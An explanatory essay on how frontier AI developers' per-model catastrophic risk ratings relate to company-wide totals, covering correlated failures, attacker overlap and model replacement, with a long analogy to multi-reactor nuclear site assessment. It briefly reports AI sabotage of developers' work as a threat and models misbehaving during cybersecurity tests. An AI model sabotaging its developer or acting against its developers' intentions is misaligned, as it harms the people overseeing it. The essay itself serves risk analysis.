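# Per-model figures and company-wide totals in frontier AI catastrophic risk reports

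## What a catastrophic risk report measures

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish reports on how likely those models are to contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by sabotaging the work of the company that runs them. These reports can be more than a hundred pages long, but the conclusion is usually just that the risk is very low or low.

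It is not always clear whether "the risk is very low" refers to a company's flagship model or to everything the company runs. Besides its flagship, a company might offer a dozen older models, host versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data), and have a newer model that only its own staff can use. The claim is stronger if it covers all of these, since an old model with weak safeguards or an unreleased one with new abilities could make it false.

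In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had an internal model called "Model 2" that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model. Anthropic rated it only "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A report that covered only released models would leave out Model 2.

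### The vocabulary

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the 2025 California law applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue is classed as "large". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are the usual examples.

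Definitions of catastrophic risk differ widely. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists two further conditions: the harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon. In a footnote to the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reserves the term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves the legal thresholds to separate compliance documents. A chemical attack that killed 60 people with a model's expert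 help would meet the Californian definition but probably not Anthropic's. When Anthropic calls a catastrophic risk very low, it is therefore not rating the risk that the law defines.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable released model in February 2026, has extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry. Anthropic screens conversations with it in real time, pays outsiders to find ways around the screening, and vets the users it exempts. The residual risk is the chance that someone still gets dangerous help from the model and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, commits the company to analysing this risk for each threat. Residual risk depends on both the model and its safeguards, so the same model would have a higher residual risk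 with weaker screening.

Most of the published statements appear in system cards and risk reports. A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, with the model's test results and a description of its safeguards. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, compares their hacking abilities with those of earlier Claude models, test by test. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risk of a developer's models and safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 report, for example, assesses each of four threats, and the company described the report's subject as "Anthropic's activities as a whole".

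Anthropic publishes a system card with every release and a risk report every three to six months, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Because risk reports are not tied to releases, each one needs a coverage date, and it describes the models and safeguards as of that day. Under the company's current policy, the coverage date can be at most 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report had a coverage date of 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5, so it did not cover that model.

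System cards and risk reports also differ in content. A system card is most informative about what a model can do and how it behaves in tests. A risk report has to consider those results together with security, monitoring and how harm might occur, and then estimate the level of risk. The same test score can support different conclusions about risk, depending on who has access to the model and what safeguards there are against misuse.

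A report's title doesn't reliably show which models a rating covers, so readers have to read the passage on scope. In February 2026, Anthropic published both its company-wide report and a Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 alone. In April, it published another risk report on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Some system cards contain ratings of overall risk as well as test results.

### Four choices behind a risk figure

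Any figure for catastrophic risk depends on which systems and harms it counts, the period it covers, and the baseline it is compared with. Developers often specify some of these and leave others open.

The choice of systems can be hard to pin down even when a document has a sentence about it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), who wrote a pilot risk report for Anthropic, stated a conclusion about "our deployed models as of Summer 2025". In the full text of Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), the evidence comes from one of them, Claude Opus 4, and later models count as covered if they meet certain conditions. The statement is about a group of models, then, while the evidence is about one member of the group, with an argument to bridge the two. Such arguments can run out as new models appear. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's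 February claim about automated research covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models but not Claude Mythos Preview. (METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims.)

Developers tend to rate each threat separately. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Someone who says the company found a very low risk is therefore citing its rating for only one threat, perhaps without noticing. A developer could combine ratings across threats, by adding up the risk from every threat a single model poses, or across models, by adding up the risk from a single threat across all the models it runs.

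A probability of catastrophe needs a stated period because chances accumulate. A risk of one in a thousand each month, if it stays the same, comes to about 1.2 percent over a year. This period is easy to confuse with a report's coverage date, which fixes the set of models, and with the interval between reports, which determines how soon the assessment will be out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as they were from 16 February to 16 March 2026. That window doesn't specify how long an agent would have to do its damage, and a plan that a model starts in March might succeed a year later.

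A developer can report all the risk its systems pose, or only the risk they add to what other developers' models already pose. Anthropic calls this added risk "marginal risk." Either can cover one model or a whole company.

The subject here is the choice of systems. The other three matter because two figures are comparable only if they match on those as well. A yearly figure for sabotage by one model and an undated figure for weapons from a whole company differ in too many ways for anyone to say which is more reassuring.

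### The per-model figure and the portfolio total

A per-model figure is an estimate or rating of the catastrophic risk from one model, which the developer usually makes when it releases the model. A portfolio total is the catastrophic risk over a stated period from all the systems that one developer runs or has released. A system is a model, version, variant or fine-tune together with its safeguards and uses, so one model can appear in the total several times. Anthropic's February report, for example, separately discusses Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals, a variant that turns down fewer requests than the public version.

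Both quantities can be expressed as probabilities. For a chosen kind of catastrophe and a chosen period, the per-model figure is the chance that the model materially contributes to at least one such catastrophe. The portfolio total is the chance that at least one of the developer's systems does. If two systems contribute to the same disaster, it counts once. The total is at least as high as the figure for the riskiest single system, and it can be higher.

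A per-model figure and the company-wide total can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer releases a new flagship model that is safer than the old one but keeps offering the old one. The per-model figure in the new system card is lower than in the previous card, so readers see an improvement. But the total may well have risen, because the company now runs one more system than before. If most users moved to the new model, the total might not have risen, because the old model would have fewer chances to do harm. Readers can't tell from the two cards whether the total rose, because that depends on how much people use each model and for what.

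Other changes never appear in a per-model figure. When the developer gives a government customer a variant with fewer refusals, the total rises but the flagship's rating doesn't change. The total falls when the developer retires an old model with weak safeguards. If it extends an unreleased model from a small research team to every engineer in the company, more people and more code are exposed to the model's actions, but there may be no new system card because the model hasn't been released.

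### Ratings in words

Published numbers for catastrophic risk are rare. In the version history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the ratings are verbal. The table of contents of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains many claims that a harm is "low", "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely".

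Risk ratings given in words can be as unclear as numbers about whether they cover one model or a whole company, and they are harder to check. In February 2026, Anthropic called the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 alone "very low but not negligible". Its company-wide report that month used the same phrase for sabotage. Both ratings could be right. Opus 4.6 was the most capable model Anthropic had released and the one its staff used most, so it may have accounted for nearly all of the company's sabotage risk. The phrase also covers a range, so the company's total could be somewhat higher than the risk from Opus 4.6 and still fall within it. But readers can't tell from the wording whether Anthropic added up the risk from its other systems and found that it made little difference, or applied the Opus 4.6 rating to the whole company. The report's sabotage analysis concentrates on Opus 4.6 and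 covers other models briefly near the end, which suggests that Anthropic reused the Opus 4.6 rating, or at least did not fully add up the risk from every model.

In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which gives some indication of how wide a range "very low" covers. A model can be riskier than all its predecessors and still get the same label. A company-wide total can likewise grow over several releases without any change of wording.

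In its company-wide report in August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings (roughly, harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", after its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the alignment risk as "low rather than very low" and referred readers to the August report for the reason. It is hard to say whether the rating in the system card describes those two models or the company's position in general.

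Verbal risk ratings cannot be added together. Suppose a developer uses "very low" for any risk under one in a thousand per year, and each of its twelve models has a risk of one in ten thousand per year. If no two models ever contribute to the same catastrophe, their combined risk is about 1.2 in a thousand, which is above the limit for "very low". If the developer published the numbers, an outsider could calculate this total and dispute the assumptions. If it published only the twelve ratings, an outsider could not check the total without also knowing the upper limit of "very low".

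Nuclear regulators faced the same problem earlier. They had mostly estimated accident risk one reactor at a time, although many sites hold several reactors as well as stores of spent fuel. After a single tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, many regulators began to consider site-level risk, which is the risk from everything at one site.

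## How risks add up across several systems

Whether a developer can add up its per-model figures to get its portfolio total depends on what "total" means. The correct total often depends on whether the systems tend to fail together. In this section, a system "fails" if it materially contributes to a catastrophe during the year, and p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the yearly chances of failure for n systems.

### Four meanings of "the total"

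The portfolio total is the chance of at least one failure. It is easy to calculate if the systems are independent, meaning that a failure of one makes a failure of another neither more nor less likely:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one system gets through the year without failing, so their product is the chance that all of them do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the same formula to the queries that users send to a single model and call the result "aggregate risk".

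Without independence the formula no longer holds, but the answer still has a floor and a ceiling:

largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The chance that at least one system fails in a given year can't be lower than the riskiest system's own chance of failing, because whenever that system fails, at least one system has failed. It can't be higher than the sum of all the systems' chances, because adding them counts every year with a failure at least once and a year with two failures twice.

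"Total risk" can also mean the expected number of failures, which is the average per year over a very long run of similar years:

E(number of failures) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This is true whether or not the systems are independent. In a record of a million such years with a tick for every failure, moving the ticks so that several fall in the same year changes how many years contain a failure, but not how many ticks there are. Each tick marks one system's failure, so a disaster to which two systems contribute gets two ticks.

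Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the harm it would do, added up over all outcomes. The expected harms of several systems can be added to get a total only if systems that fail together do as much harm as they would have done separately. Because expected harm is an average, a rare huge disaster and a frequent small one can have the same expected harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, therefore aim to estimate the chance that a year's damage exceeds a chosen amount.

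The chance that several systems all fail is the hardest of the four to get from per-model figures. If the systems fail independently, this chance is the product of their individual failure chances, p₁p₂…pₙ, which is usually tiny. Without independence, it can be as high as the smallest pᵢ.

### Six systems with a common cause

For six systems, each a separate model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, the floor and ceiling of the portfolio total are 1 and 6 in 10,000. If the systems are independent, the total is 5.9985 in 10,000, which is practically the same as the sum. The sum is nearly always this close when the probabilities are small, because it is too high only from counting years with two or more failures more than once. Here the chance of such a year is about 1 in 6.7 million.

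Now suppose a tenth of each system's risk comes from a common cause, such as a flaw in monitoring software that all six share. In a given year, the flaw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making all six systems fail. The rest of each system's risk, 9 in 100,000, is still independent. Every per-model figure remains 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one failure falls from 6 in 10,000 to 5.5 in 10,000 (6 × 9 + 1 = 55 in 100,000), because the shared risk is counted once instead of six times.

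Meanwhile, the chance that all six fail in the same year has risen from practically nothing to 1 in 100,000. If a single failure does 1 unit of harm and a joint failure does 20, the expected harm is 54 × 1 + 1 × 20 = 74 in 100,000, or 7.4 in 10,000, compared with 6 in 10,000 when the systems were independent. The right-hand column below gives the extreme case, in which the systems only fail together.

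| Per year, in units of 1 in 10,000 | Independent | A tenth of the risk is common | All of the risk is common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of at least one failure | 6.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Expected number of failures | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Chance that all six fail | about 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Expected harm | 6.0 | 7.4 | 20.0 |

For the same six per-model figures, a common cause of failure lowers the portfolio total but can raise the expected harm. A developer whose models all share one safeguard could therefore truthfully report a lower chance of catastrophe than a developer with six unrelated safeguards, yet have a higher expected harm.

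Whether the expected harm goes up depends on the assumption that a joint failure does 20 units of harm. If it did only 6 units, six times the harm of a single failure, the expected harm would stay at 6 in 10,000. Six models might do hardly more harm than one if they all helped the same group build the same weapon, but they could do much more than six times the harm if they all sabotaged their developer's work at the same time, because the staff who would have contained one model would have to deal with all six.

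The comparison also assumes the per-model figures stay the same. If a developer discovered a common cause it had overlooked, it would have to raise all six figures, which would raise the portfolio total.

The one-tenth share is invented, though nuclear analysts have used similar numbers. *A methodology for preliminary probabilistic multi-unit risk assessment*, by Tyrväinen, Björkman and colleagues, includes a worked example of a reactor with two emergency diesel generators. One in ten generator failures has a cause that also disables the other generator, and one in ten of those common-cause events also disables the generators of the reactor next door.

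### How often AI models make the same mistakes

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the common share for AI models. Researchers have instead measured how often models make the same mistakes on tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, versus 13 percent at random. Two models agreed somewhat more often if they came from the same company or were both accurate.

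How correlated two models are may depend more on their accuracy than on whether the same company made them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, reports that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. If that also holds for dangerous failures, a developer's newest models would be the most likely to fail together.

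Models also differ in ways that aren't apparent from their names or makers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how similar 38 models are from how much space a compression program could save by storing two models' answers together. It then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten other tests, on a scale from 0 (the level expected by chance) to 1 (the maximum). The most similar pairs averaged 0.167. The least similar pairs averaged 0.086, which is about half as much but still above chance.

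None of these numbers can replace the one tenth in the example. Giving the same wrong answer on an exam question is very different from sharing a weakness that lets someone build a weapon, and the 60 percent is how often two models agreed when both had failed. Still, the studies make full independence hard to believe, especially for one developer's models, which may also share training data and safeguards.

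Systems that run on the same underlying model are the extreme case. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), their failures have a correlation near one, so a bank should add up the agents' potential losses in full and take no credit for diversification. Perfect correlation makes the chance of at least one failure as low as it can be, as the right-hand column of the table shows, but it also increases how much the bank could lose in a very bad year, because all the agents lose money in the same year.

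Insurers also worry that a single cause could produce claims from many customers at once, which they call accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) judges this risk from AI to be low or manageable for now, but expects that to change quickly as businesses come to depend on a few model providers.

### One model split in two

A developer can lower its per-model figures without making anyone safer. Suppose the risk from one of the six models is proportional to how much people use it, and the developer moves half of that model's traffic to an identical copy with a different name. The developer would then list a risk of 0.5 in 10,000 on each model's system card, half the original figure. Together the two models still contribute 1 in 10,000, so the portfolio total is still about 6 in 10,000.

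Developers can lower their per-model figures without intending to. They offer models in several sizes and versions for ordinary commercial reasons, and each one takes part of the traffic that a single model would have had. Merging two models into one would instead double the per-model figure while leaving the total unchanged.

Splitting traffic evenly between two copies of a model halves the risk from each copy only if that risk grows with use. A thief who steals the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) once has both copies, however the developer divides the traffic. If the whole 1 in 10,000 risk came from theft, each copy's risk would still be 1 in 10,000 after the split. Adding the two figures would give 2 in 10,000, although the actual risk would still be 1 in 10,000.

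### Attackers who can choose among models

For risks from people misusing a model, it is more natural to count attackers than models. Murray and colleagues calculate the risk of an attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion study on hacking, one calculation uses 10 attackers who each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4 percent chance of success and $0.8 million of damage per success, for a total of about $102 million a year. The formula does not include the number of AI models available, but a new model raises the result if it brings in more attackers or makes attempts more frequent, more successful or more damaging.

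When attackers are rare, adding up per-model figures can count the same person several times. Suppose one serious attacker comes along every 1,000 years, tries all four of a developer's models, and has a 10 percent chance of success with each. Each model's figure is then 1 in 10,000 a year, and the sum is 4 in 10,000.

If the same weakness works on all four models, an attacker gets past all of them or none, so the overall chance of success is 10 percent and the true figure is 1 in 10,000. If success with one model is independent of success with the others, the attacker's chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, and the true figure is about 3.4 in 10,000. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a hacker who can get into a network either by deceiving an employee or through a software flaw. The full sum of 4 in 10,000 would be right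 only if no attacker could succeed with more than one model.

The overlap also affects how much risk a developer removes by withdrawing a model. Withdrawing one of the four lowers the sum by 1 in 10,000, but the true risk falls by about 0.7 in 10,000 if successes are independent, and not at all if all four share the same exploitable weakness, because the attacker would use another model. The attacker could also switch to another company's model, which is one reason developers like to report marginal risk.

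Adding per-model figures can also understate the total risk, because attackers can combine models. Anterola and colleagues treat some attacks as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so they multiply the chances of the steps to get the chance of the whole attack. In a two-step attack, for example, model A might give a 50 percent chance of completing step one and a 1 percent chance of completing step two, while model B gives 1 percent and 50 percent. An attacker with either model alone would succeed 0.5 percent of the time, but one who used the better model for each step would succeed 25 percent of the time. With one attacker per 1,000 years, testing each model alone would give an annual risk of 0.5 in 100,000 per model, or 1 in 100,000 in total, when the true figure is 25 in 100,000.

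The ceiling still holds here, because it applies to the risk from each model when the others are also available. On that basis, each model's risk is 25 in 100,000, since both contribute to the same successful attacks, and their sum overstates the total risk. But developers usually test the abilities of one model at a time, so their figures could easily miss such combinations.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that dependencies like these rule out simply adding up failure probabilities. This is right for expected harm and for joint failures, but the expected number of failures is always the sum of the individual probabilities. They suggest using Bayesian networks or copulas. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events linked by arrows, in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. A shared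 safeguard would have an arrow to every model it protects. A copula is a mathematical function that describes how the risks occur together, separately from the size of each system's own risk, so an analyst can vary the pattern without changing the per-model figures. Both tools require estimates of the dependencies, and there is very little data for making those estimates for catastrophic risks.

### When new models replace old ones

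Developers usually estimate a model's risk at its release, when they expect it to be popular, so the figure may be far too high by the time the next model arrives. For example, an old model might have a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and a successor that is equally risky per use. If 90 percent of the old model's use moves to the successor, the old model's risk falls to 0.1 in 10,000 and the new model's is 0.9 in 10,000, so the total is still 1 in 10,000. Adding the two release-time figures gives 2 in 10,000, which would be correct only if the old model kept all of its users and the new one attracted an equal number of additional users.

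When a company releases a new model, it mostly either moves existing exposure from one of its own models to another or adds new exposure. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives app developers access to many companies' models. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, and use of competing models didn't obviously change. After Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash that month, none of the comparable models lost traffic, so most of its use appears to have been new. Fradkin and coauthors found more generally that demand for a new model rarely comes from other developers' customers, according to *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a workshop summary by MIT FutureTech.

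Old models can lose nearly all of their users. When OpenAI (2026) announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) tracked 62 language models through 108,000 papers and found that scientists' use of models released after 2022 peaked within one to two years.

We can't conclude that GPT-4o kept only 0.1 percent of its risk, because OpenAI left it available through its API, which lets other companies build on its models. OpenAI also made no changes to the API when it announced in May that it would retire o3 from ChatGPT, according to its *Model Release Notes*. If an old model has the weakest safeguards, people who want to misuse a model have a reason to stay with it after everyone else has left. Replacement is therefore a good reason to lower an old model's figure for accidents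 in ordinary use, but a poor reason to lower its figure for misuse.

Total use can also grow while market share shrinks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that use of the top American laboratories' closed models on OpenRouter rose nearly forty-fold, from 0.34 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a week in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026, while their share of the market fell from 64 to 23 percent. OpenRouter is only one part of the market, but if a developer's use grew forty-fold everywhere, any risk proportional to use would have to fall forty-fold per token to keep the yearly total level.

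### Risk per model, per year and per use

A "per model" figure with no stated period usually covers either the model's whole time in service or some unspecified part of it. For a yearly total, only the time in service during that year counts. A model released at the start of October with a steady risk of 1 in 10,000 per year would add 0.25 in 10,000 to that calendar year's total.

Risk per unit of use is better for comparing two models with different numbers of users. Aviation regulators set limits this way. Murray and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once per billion flight hours. The total number of such failures still depends on how much airlines fly. At the limit, an airline industry that flew 30 million hours a year would expect one such failure about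 every 33 years from each type of fault. If it flew twice as much, the interval would halve, and every aircraft would still comply.

The corresponding unit for AI could be a query, a token or an hour of work by an agent. An analyst can convert risk per query into risk per year by applying the formula for independent systems to queries. The risk per query must be extremely small to keep the annual risk low. At a billion queries a day, a risk of one in a quadrillion per query gives about 3.7 in 10,000 a year. No developer can test a model on a quadrillion queries. Jones and colleagues instead measured how likely each test query was to produce a dangerous answer, and extrapolated from the queries with the highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is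 encouraging, but 90,000 is far fewer than the hundreds of billions of queries in a year of real use.

Queries also differ in how dangerous they are. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to elicit the behaviour. A million extra requests for help with spreadsheets would lower a model's average risk per query and add almost nothing to its risk per year.

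Expected harm also depends on how people get access to a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply it by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through an API and lower for a model restricted to approved users. The factor can be higher than 1 for a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can then remove the safeguards. The researchers assumed these values, but a developer can use the factor to enter public and restricted access to the same model separately in the total, each with its own exposure value.

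### Errors that all the estimates share

All of these calculations treat the per-model figures as known, but the figures are rough estimates. If the errors in six estimates are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel when the developer adds the estimates up. Errors from a shared source don't cancel. For example, the estimates for all six models may rely on the same guess about how many terrorists want a biological weapon, or on the same assumption that models behave in use as they do in tests.

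Suppose six systems each have a true risk of either 0.2 or 1.8 in 10,000, with equal chances, so that the best single estimate for each is 1 in 10,000. The expected number of failures is 6 in 10,000 whether or not the errors in these estimates are related. If the errors are unrelated, the sum of the true risks exceeds 10 in 10,000 only if all six are high, which has a 1 in 64 chance. If one mistaken assumption affects all six estimates, the risks are either all high or all low, and the chance of exceeding 10 in 10,000 is 1 in 2.

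Murray and colleagues handle uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times with values drawn at random from the plausible range. To apply this to a portfolio, an analyst would have to draw the number of terrorists once in each run and use it for every model. Drawing a new number for each model would make the total look much more certain than it is. Touzet and colleagues recommend showing a family of risk curves rather than a single curve, so that decision-makers can see how much the experts' estimates differ.

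When risk estimates share an error, a failure in one system is also evidence that the others are riskier than estimated. In the example with one mistaken assumption, a failure of any one system would make it 90 percent likely that all six risks are high, because failures are nine times as common when they are. The developer should then raise its estimate for each of the other five systems from 1 to 1.64 in 10,000, even if the systems' failures have no common cause.

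## Nuclear sites with several reactors

### Risk per reactor before 2011

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of accidents with probabilistic risk assessment. They start from an upset such as a power cut, trace the chains of equipment failures and human errors that could follow, and estimate how often each chain would end in an accident. A Level 1 assessment covers damage to the fuel in the reactor's core, Level 2 adds the release of radioactive material from the containment (the strong building around the reactor), and Level 3 adds the harm from that release. The main Level 1 result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage a reactor's fuel. Before 2011, analysts nearly always calculated it for one reactor at a time.

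Regulators also assessed risk one reactor at a time. When the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) make decisions about a particular plant, they compare its frequencies of core damage and large early releases with numerical objectives. Suppose the objective for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per year for each reactor. Six reactors on one site could each just meet it, but people living nearby would face an expected 6 damaged cores in 10,000 years.

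About 70 percent of the world's nuclear sites have two or more reactors, according to *Multi-unit Level 2 probabilistic safety assessment* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2018). South Korea had 23 reactors on four sites at the time.

American rules dealt with neighbouring reactors, but without estimating how likely a joint accident was. Kim, Jang and Kim (2017), in *Holistic Approach to Multi-Unit Site Risk Assessment*, describe two such rules. The first allows reactors to share safety equipment only if sharing would not significantly impair safety. For instance, after an accident in one reactor, the others must still be able to shut down in an orderly way. If reactors are so interconnected that an accident in one could endanger another, the second rule requires their operator to size the restricted zone around the plant as if all of them released radioactive material at once.

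The 1983 study of Seabrook in New Hampshire, where the owners planned two reactors and eventually built one, was an early attempt to quantify the risk of accidents involving both reactors. The analysts considered events that could affect both, including earthquakes, floods that disabled the cooling pumps, and a truck crashing into the transmission lines. They attributed more than 14 percent of a single reactor's core damage frequency to accidents involving both reactors, even though the design kept the two largely independent. They also concluded that an accident involving both could do much more harm than two single-reactor accidents combined.

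The subject came up again in 2005, when the United States was working out its licensing policy for new plants. Kim and colleagues cite a paper from that year in which the risk analyst K. N. Fleming argued that safety goals should apply to the whole site because some accidents could involve several reactors. In 2007, an NRC study of rules for future reactors accepted that the combined risk of new reactors on a site should meet the safety goals, but it didn't show how to calculate that risk.

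### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power supply to Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on the coast of Japan. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment. Units 1, 2 and 3, which had been running, lost their cooling, and their cores melted over the next few days. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already shut down for inspection.

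The tsunami was a common cause of the accidents, but trouble at one reactor also worsened the situation at others. On 12 March, hydrogen exploded in the Unit 1 building and wrecked a cable that workers had just laid to bring power to Unit 2. Two days later, an explosion at Unit 3 damaged the fire engines and hoses that crews had prepared for pumping seawater into Unit 2. Hydrogen from Unit 3 also travelled through connected exhaust pipes into the Unit 4 building, where it exploded on 15 March, although the Unit 4 reactor contained no fuel at the time.

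At Fukushima Daiichi, radiation and debris repeatedly stopped outdoor work. Units 1 and 2 shared a control room, so one shift of operators had to handle two failing reactors, and the plant had emergency staff and equipment for one accident rather than three. Sharing helped at Units 5 and 6, where operators powered both units from a single air-cooled generator that had survived at Unit 6.

An assessment of Unit 2 alone could have included a tsunami large enough to disable it, but probably not an explosion at a neighbouring reactor that destroyed the repairs. If the analysts assumed that the neighbouring reactors were undamaged, they would have overestimated the crew's chance of saving Unit 2 and therefore underestimated the risk even for that one reactor.

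Afterwards, an NRC task force recommended more emergency equipment for accidents at several reactors at once, as well as changes to staffing, training and command. In September 2011, the NRC's commissioners told the agency's staff to carry out a full risk assessment of an entire site.

### From one reactor to a site

Analysts usually assess a whole site by building on existing per-reactor assessments. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Multi-unit Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2023) gives a detailed method for Level 1, but only principles for Level 2 and suggested next steps for Level 3. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) describes the version of this approach that the NRC used.

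Analysts begin by listing everything on the site that could release radioactive material. This includes the reactors, the pools where spent fuel cools under water, and often dry casks for older fuel. Kim and colleagues argue that assessments must include the pools. A pool can hold three or more times as much radioactive material as a reactor core, in a building much weaker than a reactor's containment building.

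Next, analysts look for events that could disrupt more than one reactor. In the NRC's version, they excluded any event that couldn't force both reactors to shut down, immediately or later. They kept power cuts, earthquakes, high winds, certain fires and the loss of service water (which carries heat away from equipment).

The analysts then look for other reasons two reactors could have trouble at the same time. The reactors may draw on the same water supply or portable pumps, or have connected buildings. They may contain identical components with the same defect, or rely on operators with the same training and procedures. An accident can also spread from one reactor to the next, and an earthquake can break similar equipment in both.

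Organisational links between reactors are easy to miss because they don't appear on a site plan. Kim and colleagues summarise a study of 4,207 event reports that American plants sent to the NRC from 2000 to 2011. Of these, 391 (9 percent) described events that affected several reactors on a site. The most common link, in 41 percent of the 391, was organisational, such as a wrong calculation or procedure that the operator had applied to every reactor. Such mistakes can affect even reactors that share no equipment. A single piece of shared equipment was the link in 28 percent.

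Analysts represent each dependency with a coupling factor, the probability that a failure at one reactor is accompanied by the same failure at the other. The NRC team used 0.2 for most common-cause failures of equipment. It used 1 for failures in some very large groups of components, for failure to restore outside power, and for many kinds of earthquake damage. Too few failures affecting more than one reactor had been recorded to calculate these factors from data, so the team chose generic values meant to be too high rather than too low.

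The last step is to calculate how often both reactors suffer core damage. For each combination of failures that is enough to damage one core:

joint frequency = f × s × (c + p − cp)

Here f is how often that combination damages the first reactor, and s is the fraction of upsets striking the first reactor that also strike the second. The coupling factor is c, and p is the chance that the same kind of upset damages the second reactor's core for any reason. The bracket gives the chance that the second reactor fails either through the dependency or independently. Summing over all combinations gives the joint frequency for that kind of upset.

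The estimated risk that a regional grid failure damages both reactor cores can vary by a factor of several hundred depending on the coupling factors, which are the inputs with the least data. In the NRC's model, a grid failure cuts power to both reactors about once in 163 years, and a reactor that loses power this way suffers core damage about 1 time in 670. A grid failure would therefore damage both cores about once in 73 million years if the reactors failed independently, or about once in 109,000 years if they always failed together. With the coupling factors it chose, the NRC team estimated once in a million years.

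### Two reactors in the United States

The site the NRC studied has two nearly identical reactors, two connected spent fuel pools and a dry storage facility. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025) presents the results for accidents involving more than one of these, based on the plant as it was in 2012. The measures below differ in which reactors must be damaged for an accident to count.

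| Measure | What it counts | Accidents per 10,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-unit core damage frequency | Damage to one particular reactor, whatever happens to the other | 1.25 |
| Multi-unit core damage frequency | Damage to both reactors in the same accident | 0.13 |
| Single-unit-only frequency | Damage to exactly one of the two reactors | 2.24 |
| Site core damage frequency | Damage to at least one reactor | 2.37 |

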